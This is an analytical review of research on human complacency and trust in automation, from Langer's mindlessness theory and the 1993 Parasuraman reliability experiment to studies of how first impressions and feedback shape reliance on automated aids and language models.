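Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1985) reports four studies that used the photocopier method and reached the opposite conclusion. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick". In two more, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like "I don't want to wait" also won less agreement than the requests Langer and colleagues had used, and neither study replicated the 1978 result. In the last, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and their pattern of agreement again suggested that people weigh what they hear.

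This is a serious problem for the script explanation. Langer and colleagues had predicted that people would start to think if a message had an unfamiliar structure or asked for a lot. "Because I don't want to wait" has the same structure as "because I'm in a rush", so a person responding automatically should have agreed to both. People might instead half listen, noticing a selfish reason but missing an empty one. That would preserve part of the 1978 result, but it is a weaker claim than mindlessness.

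Folkes's results don't bear on the single-exposure route to mindlessness, because everyone at the photocopier had heard requests and reasons all their lives. They do show that inferring an absence of thought from behaviour is risky, and Langer has little other evidence. She holds that people can't feel themselves being mindless, because noticing it would itself be mindful, so researchers can't just ask them. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that "complacency" only relabels an error therefore applies to mindlessness too.

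The photocopier results are also hard to reconcile with the theory of premature commitment. At the photocopier, people apparently began to think once the favour became burdensome. In the invented-disorder experiment, the information became important as soon as participants received their diagnosis, but those who had ignored it at first still didn't reconsider it. Perhaps high stakes make people listen more carefully to new information but don't make them reconsider what they already believe. Neither experiment tested this, and it would matter considerably to a supervisor, who knows the stakes are high but formed an impression of the equipment long ago.

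Whether mindlessness is a fault is also debatable. Letting someone copy five pages takes about a minute, so a person who agrees without weighing the reason loses very little. *Mindful Learning* acknowledges the view, which Langer attributes to John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand among others, that mindlessness is useful because it frees limited mental resources. Langer replies by asking what people lose by being mindless, and gives antilock brakes as an example. She calls the matter unsettled, though she thinks mindless learning serves people badly.

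### Commitment through writing an estimate down

People can also hold on to a first opinion because they did think about it. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann (2017) asked people to write down an initial estimate before receiving more information. Writing it down made people's final beliefs significantly and substantially less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent, which leads people to neglect new information that challenges what they wrote.

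This is nearly the reverse of Langer's mechanism. Her participants did worse if nothing had prompted them to think early on, whereas Falk and Zimmermann's did worse if they had been asked for an early opinion. Langer also says that no motive is involved, but a wish for consistency is a motive. Both effects could be real, because Langer's task of imagining life with a disorder leaves many possibilities open, while Falk and Zimmermann's task of writing down a number means choosing one. If so, asking people to think about something when they first encounter it helps only if they don't have to reach a conclusion.

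Asking participants to estimate how likely a failure is before one occurs may be a flawed way to measure suspicion, because they may then try to stay consistent with their answer. Someone who writes "very unlikely" might be slower to notice evidence against it than someone who was never asked. The experimenter could test this by leaving some participants unasked and comparing how many failures each group catches.

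## The experiment that applied the theory to automation

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, of the Catholic University of America in Washington, applied Langer's idea to automation in two experiments that they published in 1993. None of the participants in Langer's own experiments had a machine to watch. Prinzel mistakenly credits Langer with applying the idea to automation. Her 1981 paper with Chanowitz was about an invented disorder, and Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues present the link to the cockpit as their own reasoning in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 report for the US Navy.

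The mistake makes a prediction about automation look like part of Langer's theory. The prediction could fail without being evidence against her account of illness and old age, and it could also come true for reasons unrelated to mindlessness.

### Why constant reliability should cause complacency

Routine and repetition, two of the conditions that Langer had linked to premature commitment, can both occur in an automated cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that automation with a constant success rate repeats the same experience, which should fix people's view of how well it works. If the success rate keeps changing, people should keep a more open attitude and catch more failures. The researchers expected the constant-rate and changing-rate groups to detect failures equally well at first, with a difference developing gradually.

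This was a fairly bold prediction. It meant that supervisors would get careless even with mediocre automation, as long as its reliability stayed constant, whereas the obvious guess is that they get careless when automation is very good.

The derivation relies on the reinforcement step missing from Langer's own description, and the researchers' illustrations involve repetition more than first impressions. Singh and colleagues' paper on complacency potential reprints an account of one incident. Air traffic control had told an airliner's crew to descend from 37,000 feet and cross a certain point at 24,000 feet. While entering a new speed, the captain accidentally deleted this restriction from the flight management computer. The aircraft slowed its descent, and the crew noticed only just before reaching the point, which they crossed 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence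 that the aircraft would meet any restriction they had programmed.

That confidence presumably came from many flights on which the computer had done so. In another of their examples, a pilot skips items on a take-off checklist for years without harm. But Singh and colleagues describe complacency as an attitude that arises from initial experience with automation, and neither example shows that.

An earlier experiment had failed to produce complacency. As Prinzel recounts, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours, once early and once late. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, whereas growing complacency would have made them slower. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the session had been too short and that the participants had too little to do, since pilots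 who report complacency are usually handling several tasks at once. In their own experiment, participants became poor monitors within about 20 minutes, so session length was probably not the reason.

### Groups, sessions and failure rates

The 1993 paper covers two experiments with 40 people in total. The Navy report describes 24 adults aged 19 to 43, almost certainly the participants in the first experiment. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, steering and managing fuel by hand while the automation handled the gauges. After practicing all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, each person completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks, two hours in all.

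In each of the first ten blocks, the automation corrected the same number of the 16 malfunctions for one group, 14 for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block, and half of the group started with 14. If the researchers divided the participants equally, each subgroup had six people. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off for everyone without changing the other tasks, to simulate a catastrophic failure. The table shows the malfunctions the automation left for each participant to catch in the first ten blocks.

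| Reliability | Malfunctions corrected per block | Failures left per block | Failures left in ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating, high first | 14, then 9, and so on | 2, then 7, and so on | 45 |
| Alternating, low first | 9, then 14, and so on | 7, then 2, and so on | 45 |

The original figure for the low rate is 9 out of 16, or 56.25%. Some later accounts give it as 52%, which isn't possible with 16 malfunctions, because eight corrections would make 50%.

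The constant-reliability subgroups together also averaged 45 failures per person, the same as the alternating-reliability group. This strengthens the design because people tend to detect more signals when signals are frequent. If the alternating group had been compared only with the constant high-reliability subgroup, it would have had more than twice as many failures to find.

The instructions are more of a problem, because they make a low detection rate harder to interpret. Before the first block, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, since the monitoring task would be automated, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. A participant who neglected the gauges may have been following the instruction to focus on the other tasks. Both groups heard the same instructions, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

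### What the participants caught

People whose automation alternated in reliability caught 82% of the failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. In a block with seven failures, that means catching about six rather than about two.

The gap was statistically significant in all twelve blocks except the first. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the alternating group's detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well during manual practice, and they responded equally fast to the failures they caught.

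The first block is a useful check because the groups' experiences were still equivalent. Reliability had not yet changed for anyone, and half of each group had good automation while the other half had poor automation. The alternating group was already somewhat ahead, which must have been due to chance or differences between the people in the groups. Such a lead isn't surprising with about 12 people per group, and it probably explains only a small part of the much larger gap that followed.

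Once the automation was off, both groups again had the same task and had to catch 16 malfunctions per block by themselves. The constant group improved but did not reach the alternating group's level. This result looks the most like a commitment in Langer's sense, because the groups still behaved differently after their situations had become the same. But the constant group improved within 20 minutes, so whatever its members had acquired could still change.

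In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and participants detected nearly every failure whether reliability was constant or varied. Constant reliability therefore seems to produce poor monitoring only when people have other work to do.

How much a person's misses matter depends on how many malfunctions the automation is still correcting. A person monitoring automation with constant high reliability might catch a third of its failures. The automation corrects 14 of the 16 malfunctions in a block and the person catches, on average, a third of the other two, so together they deal with about 92%. If the automation's reliability alternates and the person catches 82% of the failures, the combined figure is about 95%. The difference is small, considering how much worse the first person is at monitoring. The researchers found the largest difference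 in combined performance after the automation stopped working, when the person had to catch every malfunction.

### Repetitions of the experiment

Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether participants had missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen. They moved the gauges to the centre and had six people use automation with constant high reliability and six use automation with alternating reliability, in four half-hour sessions over two days. The constant-reliability group again monitored poorly and the other group did not. The position of the gauges is therefore an unlikely explanation, although people can look towards the middle of a screen without attending to what is there.

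The 1997 experiment left out the constant low condition because earlier participants had done equally badly with low and high constant reliability. The omission weakened the comparison, because the alternating group had 45 failures to catch over the ten blocks before the automation was off and the constant group had 20. Frequent failures could have kept the alternating group alert even if changes in reliability had no effect. Only results from the original design, which included a constant low subgroup, are evidence against this explanation.

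Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the comparison, recording eye movements as well, and also found more complacency with highly reliable automation. Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, reported the same advantage for varying reliability among 24 non-pilots. The first experiment also had 24 participants and came from the same researchers in the same period, so these may be the same people, and it is safer not to count this as an independent replication.

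The claim that the level of reliability makes no difference has held up less well. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots automation with low, moderate or high reliability, after 30 or 60 minutes of training with it. High constant reliability increased complacency. If they divided participants equally, each level had 40 people, compared with six per group in the original experiment. May and colleagues had also found in 1993 that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

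So the level of reliability probably does matter, and the original experiment was too small to detect its effect. The advantage of varying reliability is a separate result, which the researchers found with both levels represented in each group. However, the experiments supporting it were small and came mostly from one research team using one simulation. They make a large effect in that simulation credible but provide little evidence of its size elsewhere.

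### Whether first impressions were involved

The experiment could show that constant reliability leads to missed failures, but not that participants' attitude toward the automation was the reason. The researchers recorded detections, response times, steering and fuel levels, but did not measure what participants thought of the automation. Singh and colleagues explain that the 1993 experiments defined complacent behaviour as inaccuracy or delay in detecting a failure. By that definition, the constant group was complacent because it missed failures, whatever its members believed. Prinzel suggests more cautiously that the cause may have been premature cognitive commitment or perceived trust in the automation.

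Singh and colleagues compared detection with scores on the complacency questionnaire, the closest thing to a measure of attitude. Among high scorers, those with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures (r = −0.42). If about half of the 24 participants were high scorers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. Even a strong correlation would not show that the first few minutes with the gauges had fixed an attitude toward them, because the questionnaire is about automation in general.

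The main comparison was also unsuited to testing first impressions. Both groups spent the first ten minutes with automation at a steady rate and differed only afterwards. The experiment therefore tested repetition, one of Langer's two routes to mindlessness, but not single exposure, the other.

Half of the people with alternating reliability started with good automation and half with poor. According to Prinzel, the two halves' detection rates did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against a theory that puts so much weight on the first encounter. With six people in each half, the averages would have had to differ by nearly two standard deviations, a huge effect by the standards of psychology, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. And if changing reliability keeps attitudes open, as the researchers proposed, the first block should not have had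 a lasting influence on these participants. The first block should matter most in the constant group, but reliability there never changed, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the first block from that of later ones.

The group with constant low reliability is a more serious difficulty for the theory. Their automation missed seven malfunctions in every ten-minute block, starting with the first. If first impressions become fixed, these people should have decided early that the automation was poor and watched the gauges closely. Yet they missed about the same proportion of failures as the people whose automation was good. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising and used it to argue that a higher rate of failures did not explain the alternating group's success. They did not explain why constant exposure to a bad device would make someone complacent about it.

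The automation may have seemed more reliable than it was, because participants got no sign of the failures they missed. Poor monitoring therefore hid some of the evidence that would otherwise have led them to monitor more closely. In a block with constant low reliability, someone who caught a third of the failures would have seen up to nine successful corrections and only two or three failures. The automation would then seem to work about 80% of the time instead of 56%. With constant high reliability, the same detection rate would make it seem about 95% reliable.

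This can explain how neglect continues more easily than how it begins. A participant who watched carefully in the first block would have seen all seven failures and known how poor the automation was. Even an apparent success rate of 80% is hardly reassuring. It seems more likely that participants had settled on a view of their own job, for instance that the computer was now responsible for the gauges, than that they had judged the automation to be good. The experimenters' instruction to focus on the other tasks could have encouraged such a view. It came from an authority before participants had seen the automation work, which would fit Langer's account of how people accept information uncritically. But then the commitment would have come from the instructions, and the researchers would have needed to vary them to test this.

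The single-task results don't settle the question either. Participants who had only the gauges to watch may have formed the same attitude but still looked at them because they had nothing else to do, or they may never have formed it. Langer's list of causes includes extremes of workload, and watching four gauges with no other task is fairly close to the low extreme, so under the researchers' interpretation one might have expected some complacency there too.

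### Other ways constancy could have its effect

Changes in the failure rate may simply draw attention. When reliability dropped from high to low, failures went from about one every five minutes to one every minute and a half. A participant who caught two or three in quick succession had a new reason to check the gauges, and might have kept checking for a while after the automation improved again. People in the constant low group also caught failures, but the rate never changed, so they could have got used to it. On this explanation, alternating reliability acts as a reminder every 20 minutes, and the effect doesn't depend on participants having an open or a closed attitude.

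The two explanations imply different results within the alternating group. If change draws attention, people who started with good automation should have improved in the second block, when failures became more frequent. People who started with poor automation had fewer failures in the second block and should have improved only in the third. Detection should also have slipped towards the end of each good block. If people stay alert because they have never settled on an opinion, their detection should have stayed high in both good and poor blocks. The averages in the Navy report can't show which pattern occurred, because in every block half of the alternating group had good automation and half had poor.

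It's also possible that the participants were learning sensibly. Someone who has seen the success rate change knows that an estimate from ten minutes ago may be out of date, so they learn more from checking the gauges again than someone who has seen a constant rate. This explains neglect of the good automation fairly well, but not neglect of the poor automation, where a look at the gauges was still quite likely to reveal a failure that needed a response, even if it taught the participant nothing new about the success rate.

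*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers another alternative, a computer simulation of how people perform with automation. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that learn by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. This one reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effects of making the task more complex and of periodically returning control to the operator. Such models usually learn a little from each event, so the first event has no special status. Reproducing a result doesn't prove that people learn the same way, but it means the constancy effect isn't distinctive evidence for premature commitment.

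Practice could explain why the groups still differed after the automation was off. By then, a person in the alternating group who had caught 82% of the failures had spotted about 37 shifted pointers. Someone who had caught a third of the failures would have spotted about 7 if the automation's reliability was constantly high and about 23 if it was constantly low. Noticing that a wavering pointer has moved off centre and glancing at the gauges between joystick movements are both skills. Those who had practised most would have had an advantage even if everyone had become equally suspicious when the red light stopped coming on.

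None of these explanations easily accounts for why people in the constant group did not steer or manage fuel better than the others. The researchers took this result to mean that the alternating group had not improved its monitoring by taking effort away from the other tasks. But if complacent people look at the gauges less, they have more time for the other tasks and might do them better. Perhaps the glances they skipped were too short to make a measurable difference, or perhaps they looked at the gauges but failed to take in what they showed. Detection scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

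A version of the experiment in which reliability changed only once would distinguish an open attitude from a brief reaction to change. One group would have constant reliability for the full two hours. Another would have a different rate for the first ten minutes and the first group's rate after that. If the second group kept catching more failures for the whole session, that would support the idea that early variation keeps an attitude open. If its advantage disappeared after a block or two, the change had probably just caught people's attention.

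## Whether first encounters set lasting attitudes to automation

A first impression of an automated aid can last for hundreds of encounters, but experiments have given mixed results on how often this happens. The 1993 experiment found no significant difference between people whose automation started out good and those whose automation started out poor. Later researchers have tested first encounters more directly by giving people the same mix of good and bad performance in different orders. None of these experiments shows that an early impression lasted because people had accepted it without scrutiny, which is what premature cognitive commitment requires.

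### Expectations before any contact

People usually have an opinion of an automated aid before they first use it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people expected an automated aid to do better than a human helper. Similarly, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, though this may simply be because the models argued better.

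High expectations don't always lead to reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer program gave its answer only after they had given theirs. At the end, they could win cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random slides, and they chose whether to use their own answers or the program's. Even when the researchers had told people that the program did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

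People may also expect automation to make no errors, a belief researchers call the "perfect automation" schema. Each error then counts heavily against the machine. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a possible reason why people often underestimate good but imperfect aids. Someone with this belief would have little suspicion of a new device until they noticed it fail, and would be very suspicious afterwards. The belief could therefore produce complacency only while failures were absent or unnoticed.

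A warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, resembles Langer's single exposure because an authority described the aid before anyone had used it. The researchers told participants that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but its actual reliability was always 75%. After using it, participants told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% were more accurate. The initial description therefore had a lasting influence on their judgement. But if the 90% group had believed the figure, they must have lowered their estimates considerably, so they were still learning from what they saw.

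In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured 240 people's general trust in automation on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with expecting accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher at the start of a task.

### What four explanations predict

Suppose two people use aids that are equally accurate overall, but one aid makes its mistakes early and the other makes them late. If they end up with different opinions of their aids, premature commitment is only one possible explanation.

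Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people form a first estimate and then adjust it too little as evidence comes in. Unlike premature commitment, anchoring doesn't require a lack of thought at the start. Ordinary learning is a third possibility. Early experience matters at first because people have nothing else to go on, and it matters less as they see more. Finally, people may be acting on an expectation they had before they first used the aid, in which case the first encounter has no special importance.

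| Explanation | Who trusts the aid more at the end? | What should weaken the first opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | The person whose aid started well | Thinking about the aid at the first encounter |
| Anchoring | The person whose aid started well | Further evidence, but not enough |
| Ordinary learning | Neither, or the person whose aid ended well | Further evidence |
| Prior expectation | Neither | Different information before the first encounter, or clear evidence later |

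Ordinary learning can look like a fixed first impression if researchers measure it too soon. Suppose a person expects an aid to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it succeed eight times in ten. If it fails on its first use, their estimate should fall to 8/11, or 73%. If it succeeds 50 times and then fails, their estimate should fall only from 58/60 (97%) to 58/61 (95%). The early failure lowers the estimate by seven points and the late one by less than two, although the person gives every event the same weight. After all 51 uses, the estimate is 58/61 whether the failure came first or last.

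### Rising and falling reliability

The best evidence for a lasting first impression comes from *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025). In the study, 80 people judged whether an image was mostly orange or mostly blue, when the true mix was 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer on each of 300 trials, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, averaging 75% for both.

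The people who started with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout. Trust did not follow reliability in either group, even though participants received feedback on every trial. If participants had weighed all trials equally, one group would have thought the assistant 100% reliable after the first block and the other 50%, but both would have thought it 75% reliable by the end, so the gap in trust should have closed. If they had given more weight to recent trials, the improving assistant should have ended up more trusted. Ordinary learning therefore explains this result poorly, while premature commitment and anchoring both fit it.

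The size of the effect is uncertain because Holland and Neyedli report no average ratings. Their test statistic, F(1,452) = 28.1, implies that the starting level explained about 6% of the variation in trust, after allowing for the other factors. A comparison between two groups should be based on the 80 people in them, but the 452 degrees of freedom are closer to the 480 blocks that participants completed. The analysis may therefore have treated each block as a separate observation. If so, it overstated how certain the result is.

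Participants may not have noticed the changes. A ten-percentage-point drop in reliability adds only five errors to a block of 50, and *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people find such changes hard to perceive in robots. Participants are less likely to have missed the whole decline, from no errors in the first block to about 25 in the last.

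Participants' accuracy tracked the assistant's reliability, especially in the group that started with the reliable assistant. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign of complacency, because it suggests people kept following the advice as it got worse. But the colours were so evenly mixed that participants' own judgement may have been little better than guessing. If so, it was still sensible to follow an assistant that was right 60% of the time.

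Experiments that asked for more frequent and specific judgements had different results. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In one experiment, one group received advice that was 95% reliable for 40 ships, then 55% reliable for the next 40, and so on, while another group had the same phases in the opposite order.

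On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability. They lagged behind it and never fully reached it, but the most recent result had a large effect. This is what one would expect if people learn from their errors in prediction, which researchers often describe with a formula called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Strickland and colleagues found that one model fitted best in seven of the eight groups, although individuals differed considerably. In that model, a person keeps both a slow and a fast estimate. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ a lot, as they would after a sudden change in reliability.

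The slow learning rate was about 0.03 in several groups. At that rate, a person's starting estimate still has about 30% of the weight after 40 ships (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30) and 3% after 120. A first impression can therefore influence someone for a while even if they take in every piece of evidence.

These results may differ from Holland and Neyedli's because participants answered a different question. The students estimated a probability after every ship, so they had to keep thinking about how well the automation was doing. Holland and Neyedli's participants rated the statement "I can trust the automated system" every ten trials, which they could do from a general feeling. Perhaps first impressions affect that feeling more than they affect beliefs about reliability. Or frequent questions may prevent an impression from becoming fixed. Stating an estimate did not stop the students from changing it,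 although Falk and Zimmermann's work on written estimates suggested it might.

### The timing of a single error

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which people relied much less on a predictive algorithm after it made a substantial error early in their use of it, and the reduction persisted. An error after long use had a smaller effect, which soon faded. Ordinary learning would also produce a larger immediate reaction to an early error, but reliance should then recover as good predictions accumulate. The persistence is therefore better evidence for a fixed impression than the size of the first drop is. However, people who have stopped using an algorithm may pay less attention to how well it is doing, and so miss the evidence that would change their minds.

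The timing of the error had no significant effect when people had more control over how to use the predictions. This could support Langer's theory, since deciding how much weight to give each prediction requires some thought. But people with more control also have less reason to abandon the algorithm after one early mistake, because they can discount individual predictions they doubt.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite, with late errors lowering trust more than early ones. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators and showed each of them 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI either made no errors or misclassified one image, which came first, last or in between. Every error was a false alarm. Average trust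 was 3.01 out of 5 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. The lowest average, 2.72, followed a severe error on the last image.

These findings may be compatible. Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image, so people who saw a late error rated their trust almost immediately afterwards. If a late error causes a brief drop in trust, the rating would reflect the drop but not the recovery. People who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating their trust, and some changed their minds. One wrote that the AI had gone from a bad tool to a "surprisingly really good AI tool". Neither premature commitment nor strong anchoring would predict a change of mind after so little evidence.

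### Early errors and lasting distrust

Premature commitment should preserve bad impressions as well as good ones. If a supervisor's first encounters with a device go badly, the theory predicts lasting distrust and, presumably, frequent checking. So even strong evidence that first impressions last would not show that people usually become complacent. That also depends on whether most first encounters go well, as they probably do when the equipment is reliable.

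*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) gives the clearest example of lasting distrust. The study analysed data from 111 people who reviewed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods labelled by a simulated classifier. About half had taken at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest were novices. Everyone saw the same 19 correct and 21 incorrect labels, but some saw all the correct ones first and others saw all the incorrect ones first.

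The experts who first saw correct labels began with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared. Those who first saw errors began with low trust, which rose only slightly. The order made no significant difference to novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way.

Nourani and colleagues also found that experts who saw correct labels first had higher average trust over the session, but ordinary learning would produce this too. Participants rated their trust eight times, once after every five pictures. The share of labels that had been correct so far, averaged over those ratings, was about 80% when the correct labels came first and 17% when the errors came first, so even someone who kept a perfect count would have trusted the classifier more in the first case.

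The final judgements are more informative because by then everyone had seen the same labels. The experts' estimates of the classifier's accuracy still depended on the order of the labels, but on a longer trust questionnaire, the effect of order across all participants was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The experts who saw errors first also gained much less trust than the other experts lost, although the classifier's record improved for the first group about as much as it worsened for the second.

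Mindlessness was probably not the cause. All participants had to judge each label before moving on, and the experts knew enough to do so properly. One noticed that the classifier had improved but still distrusted it, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". This person had considered the new evidence and found it insufficient, whereas people who are mindless in Langer's sense don't think to look at it. The distrust may even have been justified, because a classifier that makes mistakes no entomologist would make might have a serious flaw that a run of 19 correct labels would not rule out.

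Other experts did change their minds. Of the 27 who saw errors first, 8 said their trust had increased, while 11 described strong distrust. The novices' results are weaker evidence about first impressions, because people who can't recognize errors may not realize that a classifier has started badly. Their high trust in a classifier that was wrong more than half the time fits a favourable prior expectation better than it fits an effect of first impressions.

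Work on other systems also suggests that a bad start can slow the growth of trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on an earlier experiment in which people's trust declined even as the automation improved, and suggests that the unreliable start may have hindered trust. *Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) studied trust over several sessions with an intelligent system and concluded that first impressions and later improvements in accuracy both mattered.

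Participants in the 1993 study whose automation performed poorly throughout showed no sign of lasting distrust. This may be because, unlike the entomologists, they had other tasks to do and noticed too few of the failures.

### Language models and feedback

The experiments of Jones and colleagues show that people's reliance on an adviser depends heavily on whether they find out it was wrong. Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and general facts, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

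In the first experiment, 123 people learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the answer of a model that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of a model that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 people received no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90% and 89%.

In a third experiment, 420 people were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The test was also harder, because on the last question the model had to persuade participants to give up a correct answer they had been very confident in. With feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

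People relied heavily on the model from the beginning and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as they saw the model perform well. The result supports the explanation based on prior expectations, although some of the early reliance came from the arguments themselves. In the third experiment, a bare statement of the answer persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation.

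People also cannot have been very firmly committed to a favourable view, because four clear errors substantially reduced their reliance. But the researchers did not vary the order of good and bad advice, so they could not separate the effect of the first conversation from that of the next three. Anthis, Cha and colleagues varied an AI's error rate in an experiment with 577 people and likewise found that people relied on it less after seeing more errors (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*).

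Biswas and colleagues found something closer to anchoring. Their participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%), in random order. Each task had ten trials, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. Before each task, they stated how they would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy after one correct or incorrect answer. The researchers used this to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief.

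Someone who expects 60% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier answers, should raise the estimate by (100 − 60) / (9 + 1) = 4 points after a correct answer. People moved only about half as far as this method implied. Their opinions also carried over between tasks. For every ten points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next.

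Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same AI apparently did all three, and success at one task is some evidence of general ability. The slow updating is better evidence of anchoring. But their analysis compared each task only with the one just before it, so it doesn't show whether the first task still influenced opinions in the third.

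All of these people received immediate feedback, except in some of Jones and colleagues' groups. A participant in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery who misses a failure gets no feedback, so they could keep a favourable expectation of the automation for the whole session without ignoring any evidence against it.

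## How uneventful use lowers suspicion further

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review presents a model of complacency in which neglecting automation tends to lead to more neglect. The evidence partly supports this, since trust rises while automation keeps working, and people approve more of what AI programs do as they gain experience with them. But in the most informative experiment, a longer run of successes didn't make people check less or follow more bad advice, and a single early failure kept them checking for the rest of the session.

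### Two feedback loops

In the model, a person's complacency potential depends partly on the automation. This potential leads them to give the automation less attention when they are busy. Usually nothing bad happens, because the automation hasn't failed. The lack of consequences raises the potential, so the person gives the automation even less attention next time. But when they notice a failure, the potential falls and their attention returns.

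Parasuraman and Manzey compared the first loop to learned carelessness, a concept from the psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt. People learn to be careless when they skip a precaution and nothing goes wrong. Someone who trims a hedge without safety goggles saves a little trouble, and their eyes are nearly always fine. Each time this happens, skipping the goggles seems more reasonable, although the risk hasn't changed.

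Trust in automation can grow without learned carelessness. A supervisor who checked every reading for a year and found them all correct would trust the instrument more, but would have no experience of skipping a check without harm. To separate the two, researchers could make one group check everything for a session, let another group check as it liked, and then let both groups choose. If the second group then checked less than the first but rated the automation no more reliable, that would suggest learned carelessness, though the first group might just have formed a habit of checking.

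This kind of carelessness builds up over many occasions, each rewarding the person with a little saved effort, and a bad result should undo at least some of it. It also differs in this way from premature cognitive commitment, which needs no reward and should survive a bad result.

### What a clean record can teach

The numbers in this example are an illustration. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of what happened before. The chance that n uses in a row are free of failures is

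(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, the chance of 500 uses without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most people who use it 500 times will therefore never see it fail, even if they check every output.

Those people have learned something, but less than they might think. A system ten times as reliable, failing once in 10,000 uses, would get through 500 uses without a failure about 95% of the time. A clean run is only about 1.6 times as likely with the better system, so it's weak evidence that they have the better one. By the usual 95% standard, 500 clean uses rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%.

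The problem gets worse if people notice failures only when they check. Suppose a system fails in 2% of uses and its user checks a random 10% of the outputs. The user then sees a failure in 0.2% of uses, or one in 500. The table shows what happens over 500 uses, in which the system fails ten times on average.

| Share of outputs checked | Failures seen, on average | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
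| 100% | 10 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 37% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a system fails once in 50 uses, a person who checks 5% of its outputs is as likely to see no failures as someone who checks every output of a system that fails once in 1,000 uses. If the first person concludes that the system is very good and cuts their checks to 1%, they will probably see even fewer failures.

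A user can avoid this mistake by not counting the 450 unchecked outputs as successes. If they found one failure in 50 checks, they would then correctly estimate the failure rate at 2%. However, even a careful user learns more slowly by checking less, and there is a 36% chance that 50 checks of this system would reveal no failures. The problem is also smaller where failures eventually become obvious without a check, as when a ship runs aground.

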